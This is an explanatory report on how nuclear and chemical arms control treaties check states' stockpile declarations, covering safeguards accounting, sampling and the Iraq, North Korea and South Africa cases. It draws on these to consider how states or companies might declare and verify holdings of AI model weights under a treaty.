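# Stockpile declarations in chemical and nuclear arms control as a model for declaring AI model holdings

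## What a stockpile declaration does, and what declaring an AI model would mean

A stockpile declaration is a state's formal statement of what weapons or dangerous materials it holds, how much it has and where it keeps them. Several of the main arms control treaties start with one. Each member submits its list, and inspectors and the other members then have to decide whether to believe it. Proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) face the same problem. If a treaty limited which AI models a state or company may hold, someone would have to list the models and someone else would have to check whether the list was accurate.

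A list that nobody can check does little for the other parties. In 2025 Iran declared a uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the international nuclear inspectorate. Enrichment makes uranium usable in most power reactors and, taken further, in bombs. By November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors in, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

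Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that weak checking also gives states less to fear from cheating, a better chance of getting away with it, and more reason to cheat first in case others do.

### Declare, check, watch or destroy, search

Many arms control regimes follow the same four steps. The state declares what it has. Inspectors visit the declared places and compare what they find with the list. They then monitor the listed items, or watch the state destroy them, so that the list stays accurate after the first visit. They also look for anything the state left off the list.

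In the nuclear case, as Baker describes it, states declare the amount and location of all the nuclear material on their territory. Inspectors then know where to measure the material, compare each plant's layout with its declared design, and run surveillance equipment. The declaration doesn't list secret plants, but it describes what ought to exist, so inspectors may notice something that doesn't fit. To identify a suspect site, they also need tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites, and their own analysis of the limited information they hold.

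The United States and the Soviet Union arrived at a similar arrangement for missiles and bombers in the 1980s. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, describe a system that tracked each weapon from the day it entered the accounts until its owner eliminated or converted it. The two sides regularly exchanged data on every weapon and checked a sample of the entries large enough to give an acceptable chance of catching an error. In their view, no single measure was reliable by itself, and the system worked because the measures backed each other up.

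Some treaties do not require declarations. The first US-Soviet limits on missile launchers, in 1972, relied entirely on satellites and other national intelligence for verification. This was workable because missile silos are large, fixed in place and visible from orbit. Satellites cannot show a drum of nerve agent in a bunker or a computer file. The other parties depend more on the owner's list when an item is harder to count from outside.

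### Correctness and completeness

Suppose an army depot declares 100 artillery shells but holds 110. Inspectors go to the bunker marked on the declaration, count 100 shells and confirm that they are of the declared type. The declaration is correct because everything on it exists and is as described. But it is incomplete because the depot left off ten shells stored in a disused garage. If the depot had declared 100 shells but held only 90, or if some of the 100 had been dummies, the declaration would have been incorrect.

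Inspectors can finish checking whether the list is correct once they have examined all 100 entries or a large enough random sample. They have no similar point at which they can conclude that the list is complete. Finding one extra shell would prove it incomplete, but searching an empty garage rules out only that garage, and the owner could be keeping the ten undeclared shells away from the depot.

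The IAEA uses the same two terms. Slides from its introductory course connect correctness with assurance that a state has not diverted declared material, and completeness with assurance that it has no undeclared material. Historically, inspectors checked a state's initial report for correctness first. An article in the IAEA's *Bulletin* adds that nobody can deal effectively with completeness "without a high level of co-operation with the State". However, a state with something to hide is the least likely to co-operate. Baker finds that the agency's earlier system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although in each case the weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before the state built a bomb.

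Neither check provides certainty. The IAEA (2022) acknowledges in its *Safeguards Glossary* that absolute assurance is impossible and aims for "credible assurances". Mayhew and colleagues use the phrase "sufficient confidence" and treat the threshold as a political choice that depends on the parties' past conduct, how much a violation would harm the others, and how much the treaty allows. They point out that a hidden tenth of an arsenal of 4,000 warheads matters much less than a hidden tenth of 100, and that once every state has disarmed, one or two hidden warheads could have strategic consequences. Likewise, the depot's ten extra shells would matter more if the treaty permitted none than if it permitted 100.

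### Two treaties, two fates for what a state declares

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) entered into force in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to make or acquire them, and keep the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Five members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a device before 1967. The IAEA checks that the other members keep their promise through safeguards, which are inspections and accounting to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

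Under the standard agreement, a state must send the agency an initial report on all nuclear material subject to safeguards within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The agency builds an inventory from this report and updates it using later reports and its own checks, a form of material accounting that resembles a bank audit. The IAEA stresses that the agreement covers all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state has declared it. This work has no end date. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The cameras and seals preserve what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an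 unbroken record of where declared items are, so inspectors don't have to remeasure everything at each visit.

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997 and has 193 members. Its inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague. Under the first article of the OPCW's text of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, members may never develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use chemical weapons. A new member has 30 days to make the declarations listed in the OPCW's *Article III*. It must declare whether it has any chemical weapons and, if so, their precise location, total quantity and detailed inventory. It must also declare any transfers or receipts since 1 January 1946, its past and present production plants, the laboratories and test sites it has used mainly to develop such weapons, and a general plan for destroying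 what it holds. Under the OPCW's *A. Declarations*, it must also give the geographical coordinates of each storage site and a diagram of its boundary and bunkers, and include empty munitions in the inventory.

The treaties differ in what they require after a declaration. A state under safeguards may keep and use its declared uranium and plutonium while the agency monitors them. A state with declared chemical weapons must open them to inspection immediately, may move them only to a destruction plant, and must destroy them all. The Convention set a general deadline for destruction of ten years after its entry into force.

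Monitored retention lets members keep a useful technology, and few states with power reactors would have joined a treaty that took away their fuel, but the dangerous item still exists. In a negotiating exercise that Mayhew and colleagues describe, diplomats and military experts argued over whether states should store surplus bomb material or dilute it until it was no longer fit for weapons. Those who favoured dilution argued that storage alone did too little to guarantee that the owner would not put the material back to use. Destruction removes that worry for everything on the list. It also simplifies the rule, because once the declared stock is gone, any undeclared shell that turns up is one the state should not have had. However, an incomplete list has more serious consequences under destruction, for the reason the depot example gives.

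The division has exceptions. The Convention allows toxic chemicals for industry, medicine, research, and protection against chemical attack, as long as the types and quantities fit the purpose. Safeguards can end on nuclear material that a reactor has consumed or that a state has diluted so much that it has no relevant nuclear use.

### What there would be to declare

An AI model of the kind now in wide use is physically a set of files. The files contain the model's weights, which are the numbers a computer needs to calculate an output, such as an answer, from an input, such as a typed question. These models have billions of weights, and some have a trillion or more.

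Training produces these numbers. The developer typically starts with random weights, has a computer generate outputs for a huge body of text, images or practice tasks, measures how far the outputs fall short, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the shortfall. The computer repeats this an enormous number of times. Training the largest models takes many thousands of AI chips, processors designed to carry out very many multiplications at once, and lasts weeks or months. Developers install these chips in data centres, buildings with the power supply and cooling that so many chips need. People often express computing capacity as a number of H100s, a chip made by the US company Nvidia.

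Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. It requires the weights and some AI chips, but not the training data, and running a single copy takes far fewer chips than training did. Anyone who obtains the weights therefore gets the result of the training without paying for it.

This makes weights rather like weapon-usable nuclear material. Baker explains that the IAEA concentrates on uranium and plutonium largely because obtaining them in weapon-usable form is the hardest step towards a bomb, while designing and assembling the device is comparatively simple. Training is similarly the expensive step towards a powerful model. Baker's second reason is that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track, because they are relatively rare and emit radiation. That reason does not apply to weights, which are files that a computer can copy like any others.

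A declaration of model holdings based on chemical declarations might begin with whether the holder has any model of the regulated kind. For each model, it might then list the name and version, the number of copies, the sites and machines that store them (including backups), the people who can read or copy the files, and any transfers to or from other holders. It might end with what the holder intends to do with the model. The parties would first have to settle some definitions. Developers often train a finished model a little further to suit it to a new task, and the treaty would have to state whether the altered version is a new entry or another copy of the old one. It would also need a rule for the working copies that a data centre loads onto its chips to answer users' requests. Chemical negotiators faced similar questions and settled one of them by purpose, so that a toxic chemical counts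 as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted use.

Such a list would be sensitive because it would show a spy where the weights are and whom to bribe. Mayhew and colleagues note the same drawback in nuclear arms control, where current data on missile locations help inspectors but could also help an enemy target the missiles. Baker thinks states could accept disclosing their data centres, since nearly all of them disclosed their nuclear energy sites and the two superpowers even shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. That argument is about sites, so it offers less reassurance about listing the employees who can copy a particular file.

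A declaration is still useful because some possible rules can't be checked without one. Baker considers rules on training, for example that a developer must stop training a large model once its ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a set level. Such a rule would not cover models that already exist. For those, governments might want to limit possession, for example by banning models above a certain level of hacking ability or by allowing only certain holders to keep them under agreed security. Checking compliance with such a limit requires knowing who holds which models.

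Such a limit could take two forms, based on the nuclear and chemical treaties. Under monitored retention, a company would declare its model and keep running it, while inspectors monitored where the copies were and perhaps how the company used them. Under destruction, every holder of a prohibited model would declare its copies and delete them before witnesses. Both forms depend on a correct and complete declaration. An omission would be more serious under destruction, because a single surviving copy would be enough to run the model again.

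Whether states or companies could declare AI models in either of these ways depends on how inspectors have checked that declarations of uranium and nerve agent are accurate and complete, and on how far their methods work on files. Inspectors can often confirm that a declared model is what its holder claims, but they would have great difficulty confirming that no other copy exists. Most AI proposals call for declaring chips, data centres and training runs, so it also matters whether doing so gets around that difficulty.

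## Counting declared nuclear material from 1970 to 1990

When the NPT entered into force in 1970, it required members without nuclear weapons to conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA, but no standard text existed. Mayhew and colleagues recount that the agency's Board of Governors set up a special committee to negotiate one. The result was the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153. Under earlier agreements, states had accepted safeguards only on specified plants or materials. An IAEA paper for its General Conference describes the new text as a shift to the full fuel cycle, the chain of plants that turn uranium into reactor fuel, use it and deal with what is left.

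The agreement aims to detect any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in good time, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use to make nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". Because of that last phrase, inspectors can raise the question of diversion when plutonium is missing without explanation, even if they haven't found a bomb workshop.

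### From the initial report to routine inspection

INFCIRC/153 requires each state to run a national accounting system, in which plant operators measure and record their nuclear material. The agency then checks the results with its own measurements. Plants are divided into material balance areas, each of which may be a whole reactor or one section of a factory, as long as people can measure everything that crosses its boundary and take stock of everything inside.

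Some material stays out of the count. Full accounting begins only when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, so it does not apply to mines and ore-processing plants. A state can ask to exempt small amounts. It can also withdraw material for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine propulsion, if it tells the agency how much it has withdrawn.

Besides its initial report, the state supplies design information on each plant, including its purpose, capacity, location and layout, how material moves through it, and the operator's accounting procedures. The agency uses this information to draw the boundaries of the material balance areas and to choose "strategic points", the places where inspectors can get the information they need by combining measurements and surveillance. Inspectors may visit the plant to check that it matches its description. If a drawing is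 especially sensitive, the state can keep it on its own premises and let the agency study it there.

Inspectors first check the state's initial report through ad hoc inspections, during which they may go to any location where the report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates that there is nuclear material. Once the agency and the state have agreed on the strategic points, inspectors move to routine inspections, with access only to those points and the plant's records. They compare the state's reports with the records, measure material, take samples, check that the operator's instruments are calibrated, and attach seals. The state reports each month's changes in stock within 30 days of the month's end and sends a full balance within 30 days of each stocktaking.

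The negotiators limited how much inspection a state would have to accept. A reactor can receive at most 50 inspector-days of routine inspection a year. For larger plants that process plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the ceiling is at least 450 inspector-days. Inspectors normally give those plants at least 24 hours' notice and reactors at least a week's, although they may make some routine visits unannounced. They may not operate any equipment themselves. The state can object to individual inspectors and have its own officials accompany the rest.

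### The material balance

At the end of each accounting period, usually a year, the operator takes stock and closes the books with a simple sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Receipts here include any plutonium a reactor produces, and shipments include measured waste and losses through radioactive decay. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. According to the books, it should hold 600 kg. If the stocktaking finds 590 kg, then 10 kg is unaccounted for. The method works because a kilogram of plutonium can be in only one place at a time, which is not true of a file of model weights.

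The significance of those 10 kg depends on the kind of plant. A power reactor holds its fuel in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count, so the IAEA expects the balance to be exactly zero and investigates any other result. Other plants handle material in bulk, as liquid, gas, powder or many small pellets. Their balance is almost never zero, and sometimes the plant appears to have gained material. The agency's safeguards were better established at reactors. In an overview of its safeguards procedures, the IAEA reported extensive experience with the most common type of power reactor, but said that safeguards had reached different degrees of development at different kinds of plant.

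Some of the discrepancy at a bulk plant comes from the instruments. Random errors tend to cancel out over many measurements, but repeated weighing won't correct a scale that always reads slightly high. Powder also sticks to pipes, filters and equipment walls. The IAEA calls this residue hold-up, and operators estimate most of it from models that are less accurate than ordinary measurements. Some of it comes out only when workers dismantle the plant.

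In the 1970s the agency used operating experience to set out how accurately each kind of plant should be able to balance its nuclear material accounts. The expected error is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel and 1% for plutonium reprocessing, which dissolves spent reactor fuel to separate its plutonium. It is 4% for separate stores of scrap and 25% for stores of waste.

### How large a loss the balance can reveal

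Whether a 1% error matters depends on how much material a bomb requires. The IAEA's unit is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which the making of one nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235). For less enriched uranium, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. These amounts allow for material lost in making the bomb.

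The agency also set goals for how soon it should detect a diversion. The IAEA's 2001 glossary lists them as one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for material that needs further enrichment or time in a reactor. They roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts, which is one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds and one to three months for spent fuel. The goals are based on the cautious assumption that the state has already built the secret plants it needs for this work and tested the rest of the weapon.

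At a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% error gives the annual balance a standard error of 80 kg. Even if nobody has taken anything, the material unaccounted for will be more than 80 kg above or below zero in about one year out of three.

To keep false alarms down to 5%, the agency must set its alarm threshold at a shortfall of 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kg. A real loss of 132 kg would cross that threshold only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. A loss must be another 1.645 standard errors larger to be detected 95% of the time, for a total of about 3.3 standard errors, or 264 kg. That is 33 significant quantities. Taking a single significant quantity would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%.

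Lyman (2005) recalls in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied the same formula in 1990 to the large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan and got 246 kg. The agency had already acknowledged that it could not meet the goal of one significant quantity at such plants. For a time it used a relaxed "accountancy verification goal" based on what measurements could detect, but it dropped this goal from its revised criteria in 1991. Some people saw the change as a tightening of standards, but Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, thinks it could equally have been a way to hide an embarrassing number.

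He also argues that the agency should tolerate more false alarms to improve its chance of catching a real diversion. That would help only a little on the figures above. With the threshold at 80 kg, an honest plant would face an alarm about one year in six, and the smallest loss detected 95% of the time would still be around 212 kg. Closing the balance more often would help more. If the same 1% error applied to one month's throughput of 667 kg, the detectable loss would fall to about 22 kg. But operators have to clear out as much equipment as they can before taking stock, and a patient state could remove a smaller amount every month.

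Discrepancies at two Japanese plants at Tokai that started up in this period lasted for years. One of them, a plutonium fuel plant that opened in 1988, had 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for by 1994. The operator believed that this was powder stuck in the equipment and had built a system to measure it in place, with an error of about 15%. Lyman points out that even if all 69 kg was in the equipment, the agency could not use those measurements to rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The operator spent $100 million on removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, and in 1996 announced that the unaccounted-for amount was below 10 kg.

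The other was a reprocessing plant that opened in 1977. In 2003 Japan disclosed that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium over its lifetime than had supposedly arrived in spent fuel, a gap of nearly 3%. A few months later Japan attributed 147 kg of this to waste, fuel casings and radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could have known those amounts so precisely. Neither case is evidence that Japan diverted anything, but both show that inspectors may need years to resolve a large unexplained balance, which the agency aims to do within a month.

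Material accounting has sometimes revealed problems that other systems missed. In 2005 the safeguards staff at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, noticed that too little plutonium was arriving in one of the measuring tanks. A pipe had been leaking for eight months, and the spilt liquid contained an estimated 190 kg of plutonium. Several of the plant's safety indicators were malfunctioning, so the shortfall in the accounts was the first sign of the leak.

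### Sampling the list

The balance shows a loss only if the operator's own figures reflect it. If someone takes 8 kg from a store and leaves the records unchanged, the books still balance. The IAEA distinguishes this from a state reporting its reduced stock truthfully and hoping the shortfall will pass for measurement error. If the records are false, inspectors have to open or measure the containers themselves.

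They have several ways of doing so. They can weigh a container, measure the neutrons or gamma rays that its contents emit, or send a small sample to the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria. Spent fuel in a storage pool gives off a faint blue glow, which inspectors can observe from above to tell real fuel from dummies. But they rarely have time to examine everything with the most accurate method, so they choose containers at random. The agency calculates how many they need with this formula:

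n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items on the list, and n is the number to check. D is the smallest number of items a thief would have to empty to obtain the amount in question, and β is the chance of missing the theft that the agency will accept. The formula is an approximation. If inspectors check a fraction n/N of the items, the chance that they skip any particular emptied item is 1 − n/N, and the chance that they skip all D of them is roughly (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

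Suppose a store lists 500 cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium. A thief who wants 8 kg must empty four cans, so D is 4. For a 90% chance of detecting the theft, β (the chance of missing it) is 0.1, and inspectors need to check 219 cans. They need to check 80 cans for a 50% chance and 28 for a 20% chance. The agency uses all three levels, depending on how much assurance it wants.

The formula assumes that inspectors will recognise an emptied can when they measure one. A thief could instead take the same 8 kg by removing 16 grams from each of the 500 cans. Each can would then be short by only 0.8%, which a quick radiation reading might not show. The agency therefore splits its sample, checking many items with a rapid method that detects empty cans and fewer with a precise method that detects small shortages.

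Now suppose the state has another can in a building it never declared. That can isn't one of the N items, so inspectors wouldn't find it even if they checked all 500 cans instead of 219. The 90% is the chance of detecting a false entry on the list, and changing β doesn't help detect items left off it.

The material balance also cannot detect plutonium that is made and stored in secret. If a state makes 20 kg of plutonium in a secret reactor and keeps it in a secret store, those 20 kg do not appear in the opening stock, receipts, shipments or closing stock of any declared plant. The plant in the earlier example would still report 10 kg unaccounted for. More accurate instruments would reduce the error on that figure but would not help detect the secret reactor.

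### What seals and cameras add

An inspector's measurement is valid for the day it was made. INFCIRC/153 makes accounting the measure of fundamental importance and names containment and surveillance as "important complementary measures", which help keep the result valid between visits. Containment is any physical barrier that stops people from reaching the material unnoticed, such as the walls of a vault or the lid of a drum. Surveillance means watching, usually with cameras and sometimes with radiation detectors that record whether spent fuel has passed through a doorway.

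Inspectors use seals to maintain continuity of knowledge between visits. A seal might be a metal wire threaded through the lid of a drum and closed with a device that carries a unique number and markings. Opening the drum requires breaking the seal or cutting through the container, so the inspector examines both on the next visit. If both are intact, the inspector can usually rely on the earlier measurement.

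Seals and cameras also make some kinds of cheating harder. A state that had removed material from one plant could borrow replacement material from another during an inspection, then return it before inspectors reached the second plant. Inspectors can prevent this by sealing each batch after counting it. Cameras at a reactor can show whether someone has moved fuel between inspections. This matters for the one-month and three-month goals because the full stocktaking happens only about once a year.

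These devices establish much less on their own. Workers break seals by accident or in emergencies, so a broken seal does not prove theft, and the agency responds by measuring the material again. An intact seal is only as reliable as the measurement made before it was applied, because the inspector may have sealed a drum without noticing that it contained a dummy. By 1990 the IAEA also expected automation to make measurement harder, since plants that handled fuel by remote control would give inspectors less access to the material.

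### All material in law, declared sites in practice

INFCIRC/153 gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards cover undeclared as well as declared material. But until the early 1990s, the agency concentrated on declared material at declared locations. It changed this approach after inspectors discovered undeclared material and activities in some states with INFCIRC/153 agreements, most importantly Iraq's hidden weapons programme in 1991.

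The agreement itself is part of the explanation. On routine inspections, inspectors may go only to the agreed strategic points, and the agency may ask for only the minimum information it needs. The rules on new plants were also loose. Before 1992, a state normally had to provide preliminary design information only 180 days before it brought nuclear material into a new plant. Until that deadline, it could spend years building an enrichment plant without telling the agency and not break that rule.

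The agreement lets the agency request a special inspection and access to additional places if it considers the information from a state, including the state's explanations and the results of routine inspections, inadequate. The two sides must consult first, and the state must agree to the extra access. If it refuses, the dispute can go to arbitration, and in an urgent case the Board can call on the state to act without delay. But the agency needs some reason to ask about a secret site, and well-kept accounts from the declared plants will not provide one.

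The accounts provided some checks beyond a single plant. States must give advance notice of larger shipments of nuclear material across their borders, and the agency compares what one state says it sent with what another says it received. The exporter's records could therefore expose a state that imported safeguarded uranium and left it out of its reports. This comparison cannot reveal uranium that a state mined and processed at home in secret, because no other state has a record of it.

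Undeclared material can also come from a declared plant. The IAEA gives the example of an operator who places extra uranium in a safeguarded reactor, leaves it there until some of it has turned into plutonium, and then removes it, without recording either material. Inspectors had a reasonable chance of noticing this because they had the reactor's design information and operating records and could put cameras above the fuel. They had no such information or access for a reactor the state had concealed.

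The later reforms built on this accounting system. The IAEA (2014) said that accounting for nuclear material and checking the accounts in the field would "remain at the core" of safeguards. The older limit on what the agency can conclude also remains for some states. According to Hiroshima for Peace, in the early 2020s 45 states had a comprehensive agreement but not the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. For each of them, the agency concluded only that declared nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use.

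## The search for undeclared nuclear material since 1991

### Iraq: a weapons programme beside the inspected reactors

Iraq was one of the states whose accounts had looked sound. It joined the NPT in 1969, and under its safeguards agreement inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre, outside Baghdad, about twice a year. They counted the highly enriched uranium fuel for two small research reactors and found all of it, including in November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait.

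The count was correct, but inspectors went only to the buildings that held declared material. Elsewhere on the same site, Iraqi scientists were developing ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. Iraq was also building enrichment plants at places it had never declared.

In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear-weapon material and equipment and give them up. Iraq's first declarations listed little beyond the fuel already under safeguards. The Council had given IAEA inspectors search rights that no safeguards agreement contained, and governments passed them intelligence about where to look. In June, inspectors caught up with a convoy of trucks leaving a military site and photographed the cargo while Iraqi guards fired into the air. The trucks carried huge magnets for calutrons, machines that bend a beam of uranium atoms in a magnetic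 field so that the lighter uranium-235 follows a tighter curve and collects separately. The United States had used calutrons for its first uranium bomb and then dropped them as inefficient, so few people were watching for new ones. In July, Iraq admitted to a large enrichment programme.

In September 1991 inspectors seized documents on bomb design, and Iraqi troops held the inspectors in a car park for four days to get the papers back. In 1995, after a senior official in charge of the weapons programmes defected, Iraq also admitted to a 1990 crash plan to make a bomb from its safeguarded reactor fuel. Inspectors would have noticed the missing fuel on their next visit, but Iraq hoped to finish most of the work between visits.

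These discoveries came from satellite images, captured papers, a defector, and search rights that Iraq accepted only because it had lost a war. Nuclear accounting contributed almost nothing to them.

Iraq also illustrates the opposite difficulty. Having once submitted a false list, it had no document or site that would prove its new one complete. By March 2003, after several months of renewed inspections, the IAEA had reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, partly because they did not believe that Iraq had declared everything. American investigators then searched the country with full control of it and found no revived programme.

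The IAEA's Board responded to the 1991 discoveries by affirming that the agency could use special inspections to look for undeclared material. In 1992 the Board also closed the loophole that had let a state build a plant for years before describing it. The new rule, modified Code 3.1, requires a state to submit design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear plant or authorises construction. North Korea soon tested the Board's position on special inspections.

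### North Korea: samples that contradicted the declaration

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It submitted its initial report to the IAEA on 4 May. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright 1994) puts the declared amount of separated plutonium at about 100 grams, and other accounts give 90. Either amount is far too small for a bomb. North Korean officials said they had separated it in a single run in 1990, using a few damaged fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon. They also invited the IAEA to visit any site in the country, including sites missing from the report.

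Inspectors sampled the plutonium, the waste left from separating it, and dust inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle the purified metal or powder. The plant had no proper way to reach its most radioactive waste, so technicians had to improvise one. Laboratories in Austria, other European countries and the United States then analysed the samples.

One test dated the plutonium. Reactor plutonium includes a little plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Purifying plutonium removes the americium, which then starts to build up again from zero. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining plutonium-241 atom, the time since purification in years is approximately:

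t = 14.3 × log₂(1 + R)

A ratio of 5% means that someone purified the plutonium about one year earlier, 10% about two years, and 16% about three. If North Korea had run the plant only once, all the glove-box samples should have given the same date. According to Albright, they pointed to separate runs in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The second test compared the plutonium with the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the higher its proportion of plutonium-240, because some of its plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron and becomes plutonium-240. Plutonium and waste from the same rods should therefore have the same proportion of plutonium-240. They did not, so the plant must have processed other fuel as well. The measurements also implied that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea had declared, and so would have contained more plutonium.

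North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the agency had misjudged how unevenly a reactor irradiates its fuel. Some American and IAEA officials thought this might explain a few of the inconsistencies, but it did not explain the glove boxes.

These tests succeeded where a material balance would have failed because North Korea had apparently used the same plant for declared and undeclared work, and the undeclared runs left residue in equipment that inspectors could reach. But inspectors could not determine from the residue how much plutonium had passed through the plant. One explanation they considered, extra fuel from a research reactor, would have yielded at most a few tens of grams more. The other, extra fuel from the Yongbyon reactor, could have yielded several kilograms. Albright, who also draws on intelligence, estimates that North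 Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kg, enough for one or perhaps two bombs.

Analysing more waste might have narrowed the range. American satellite photographs showed what looked like two hidden waste sites near the plant. One was an outdoor store that someone had covered with earth and landscaped. The other was a two-storey building that now looked like it had one storey, because earth surrounded the lower floor. Earlier pictures showed trenches, possibly for pipes, running to it from the separation plant. Inspectors had visited the building in September 1992, before they received the photographs, and had seen no sign of a basement.

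When the agency asked to return and take samples, North Korea withdrew its open invitation. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the request relied on information from a third party. The agency answered that military status did not exempt a site, and that it could not ignore what it had been told about the two sites because its own samples had already cast doubt on whether North Korea's initial report was complete.

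On 9 February 1993 the director general, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection in North Korea. The agency had carried out one in Romania the year before, at the new government's invitation, but this was the first it had demanded from an unwilling state. The Board backed the demand on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, just before the withdrawal took effect.

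The fuel in the reactor was another way to check North Korea's past activity. North Korea maintained that nearly all of it had been there since the reactor started in 1986, in which case each rod should show about eight years of irradiation, in a pattern that depended on its position in the core. Fresher rods would have suggested that North Korea had removed an earlier load and perhaps separated its plutonium. When the fuel was due to come out in 1994, the agency asked to select a few hundred rods from particular positions. North Korea refused, and worked around the clock to empty the reactor with a machine that Western intelligence had not known about. It offered samples from the storage pond instead, but by then nobody could have told which part of the core a rod had come from. By 2 June it was too late to select the rods. The fuel was still there, and Albright estimates that it contained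 25 kg of plutonium, give or take 8 kg, but the agency could no longer use it to check whether an earlier load had been removed.

The special inspection never took place. North Korea left the NPT in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and expelled the last inspectors in 2009. The IAEA now follows North Korea's nuclear programme largely from satellite images. In 2026 it reported signs that an enrichment plant at Kangson, near the capital, had begun operating in January, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says*.

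### South Africa and nuclear archaeology

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and reported its nuclear material later that year, including highly enriched uranium from a pilot plant at Valindaba, near Pretoria. A safeguards declaration lists the material a state has but does not require a history of its weapons, and South Africa did not state what the uranium had been for. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had built six nuclear bombs, started a seventh, and dismantled them all before joining the treaty.

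The agency wanted to know whether South Africa had produced more highly enriched uranium than it had declared. The government let inspectors go anywhere, at any time, within reason. The inspectors interviewed people who had worked on the bombs, examined the dismantled parts and test shafts, and read more than a decade of the pilot plant's operating records.

Reconstructing past production from records and physical remains is often called nuclear archaeology. For an enrichment plant it relies on the fact that enrichment sorts uranium atoms without creating or destroying any. Natural uranium goes in, and enriched product and depleted waste, known as tails, come out. All the uranium-235 in the feed must be in one or the other. This gives:

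P = F × (f − w) / (p − w)

P and F are the masses of the product and feed, and f, p and w are the percentages of uranium-235 in the feed, product and tails.

Suppose a plant consumed 100,000 kg of natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, and left tails averaging 0.45%. If the product was 90% uranium-235, the plant must have made about 291 kg of it. Inspectors can compare this with the declared stock and any losses. They can test the figures by measuring the stored tails, checking whether the plant used enough electricity for that much enrichment, and looking for daily records that do not fit the rest. Forging thousands of log entries that agree with each other and with the stored tails is much harder than forging one annual total.

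However, the answer is very sensitive to the enrichment of the tails. If they actually averaged 0.42% uranium-235, the plant would have made about 325 kg. An error of three hundredths of a percentage point therefore changes the estimate by 33 kg, which contains more than a significant quantity of uranium-235. Drums may have gone missing, old instruments may have been badly calibrated, and a plant that often broke down or changed its settings will have produced tails of varying enrichment.

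In South Africa, early calculations showed apparent discrepancies, and inspectors had to go back to the records and the enrichment tails to narrow them. In September 1993 the IAEA reported that it had found no indication that the inventory was incomplete, but it did not formally conclude until 2010 that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use. South Africa's co-operation gave inspectors far better evidence than they had in North Korea, but they still had to judge whether the remaining gap was small enough to accept.

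Many early plutonium reactors contain large blocks of graphite with traces of elements such as boron and titanium. Neutrons from the fuel slowly change the proportions of the isotopes in these traces. By measuring samples from many parts of the graphite, scientists can estimate how many neutrons the reactor produced over its lifetime, and from that how much plutonium it could have made, to within a few per cent. The method doesn't depend on the owner's records, but it can't show where the plutonium went.

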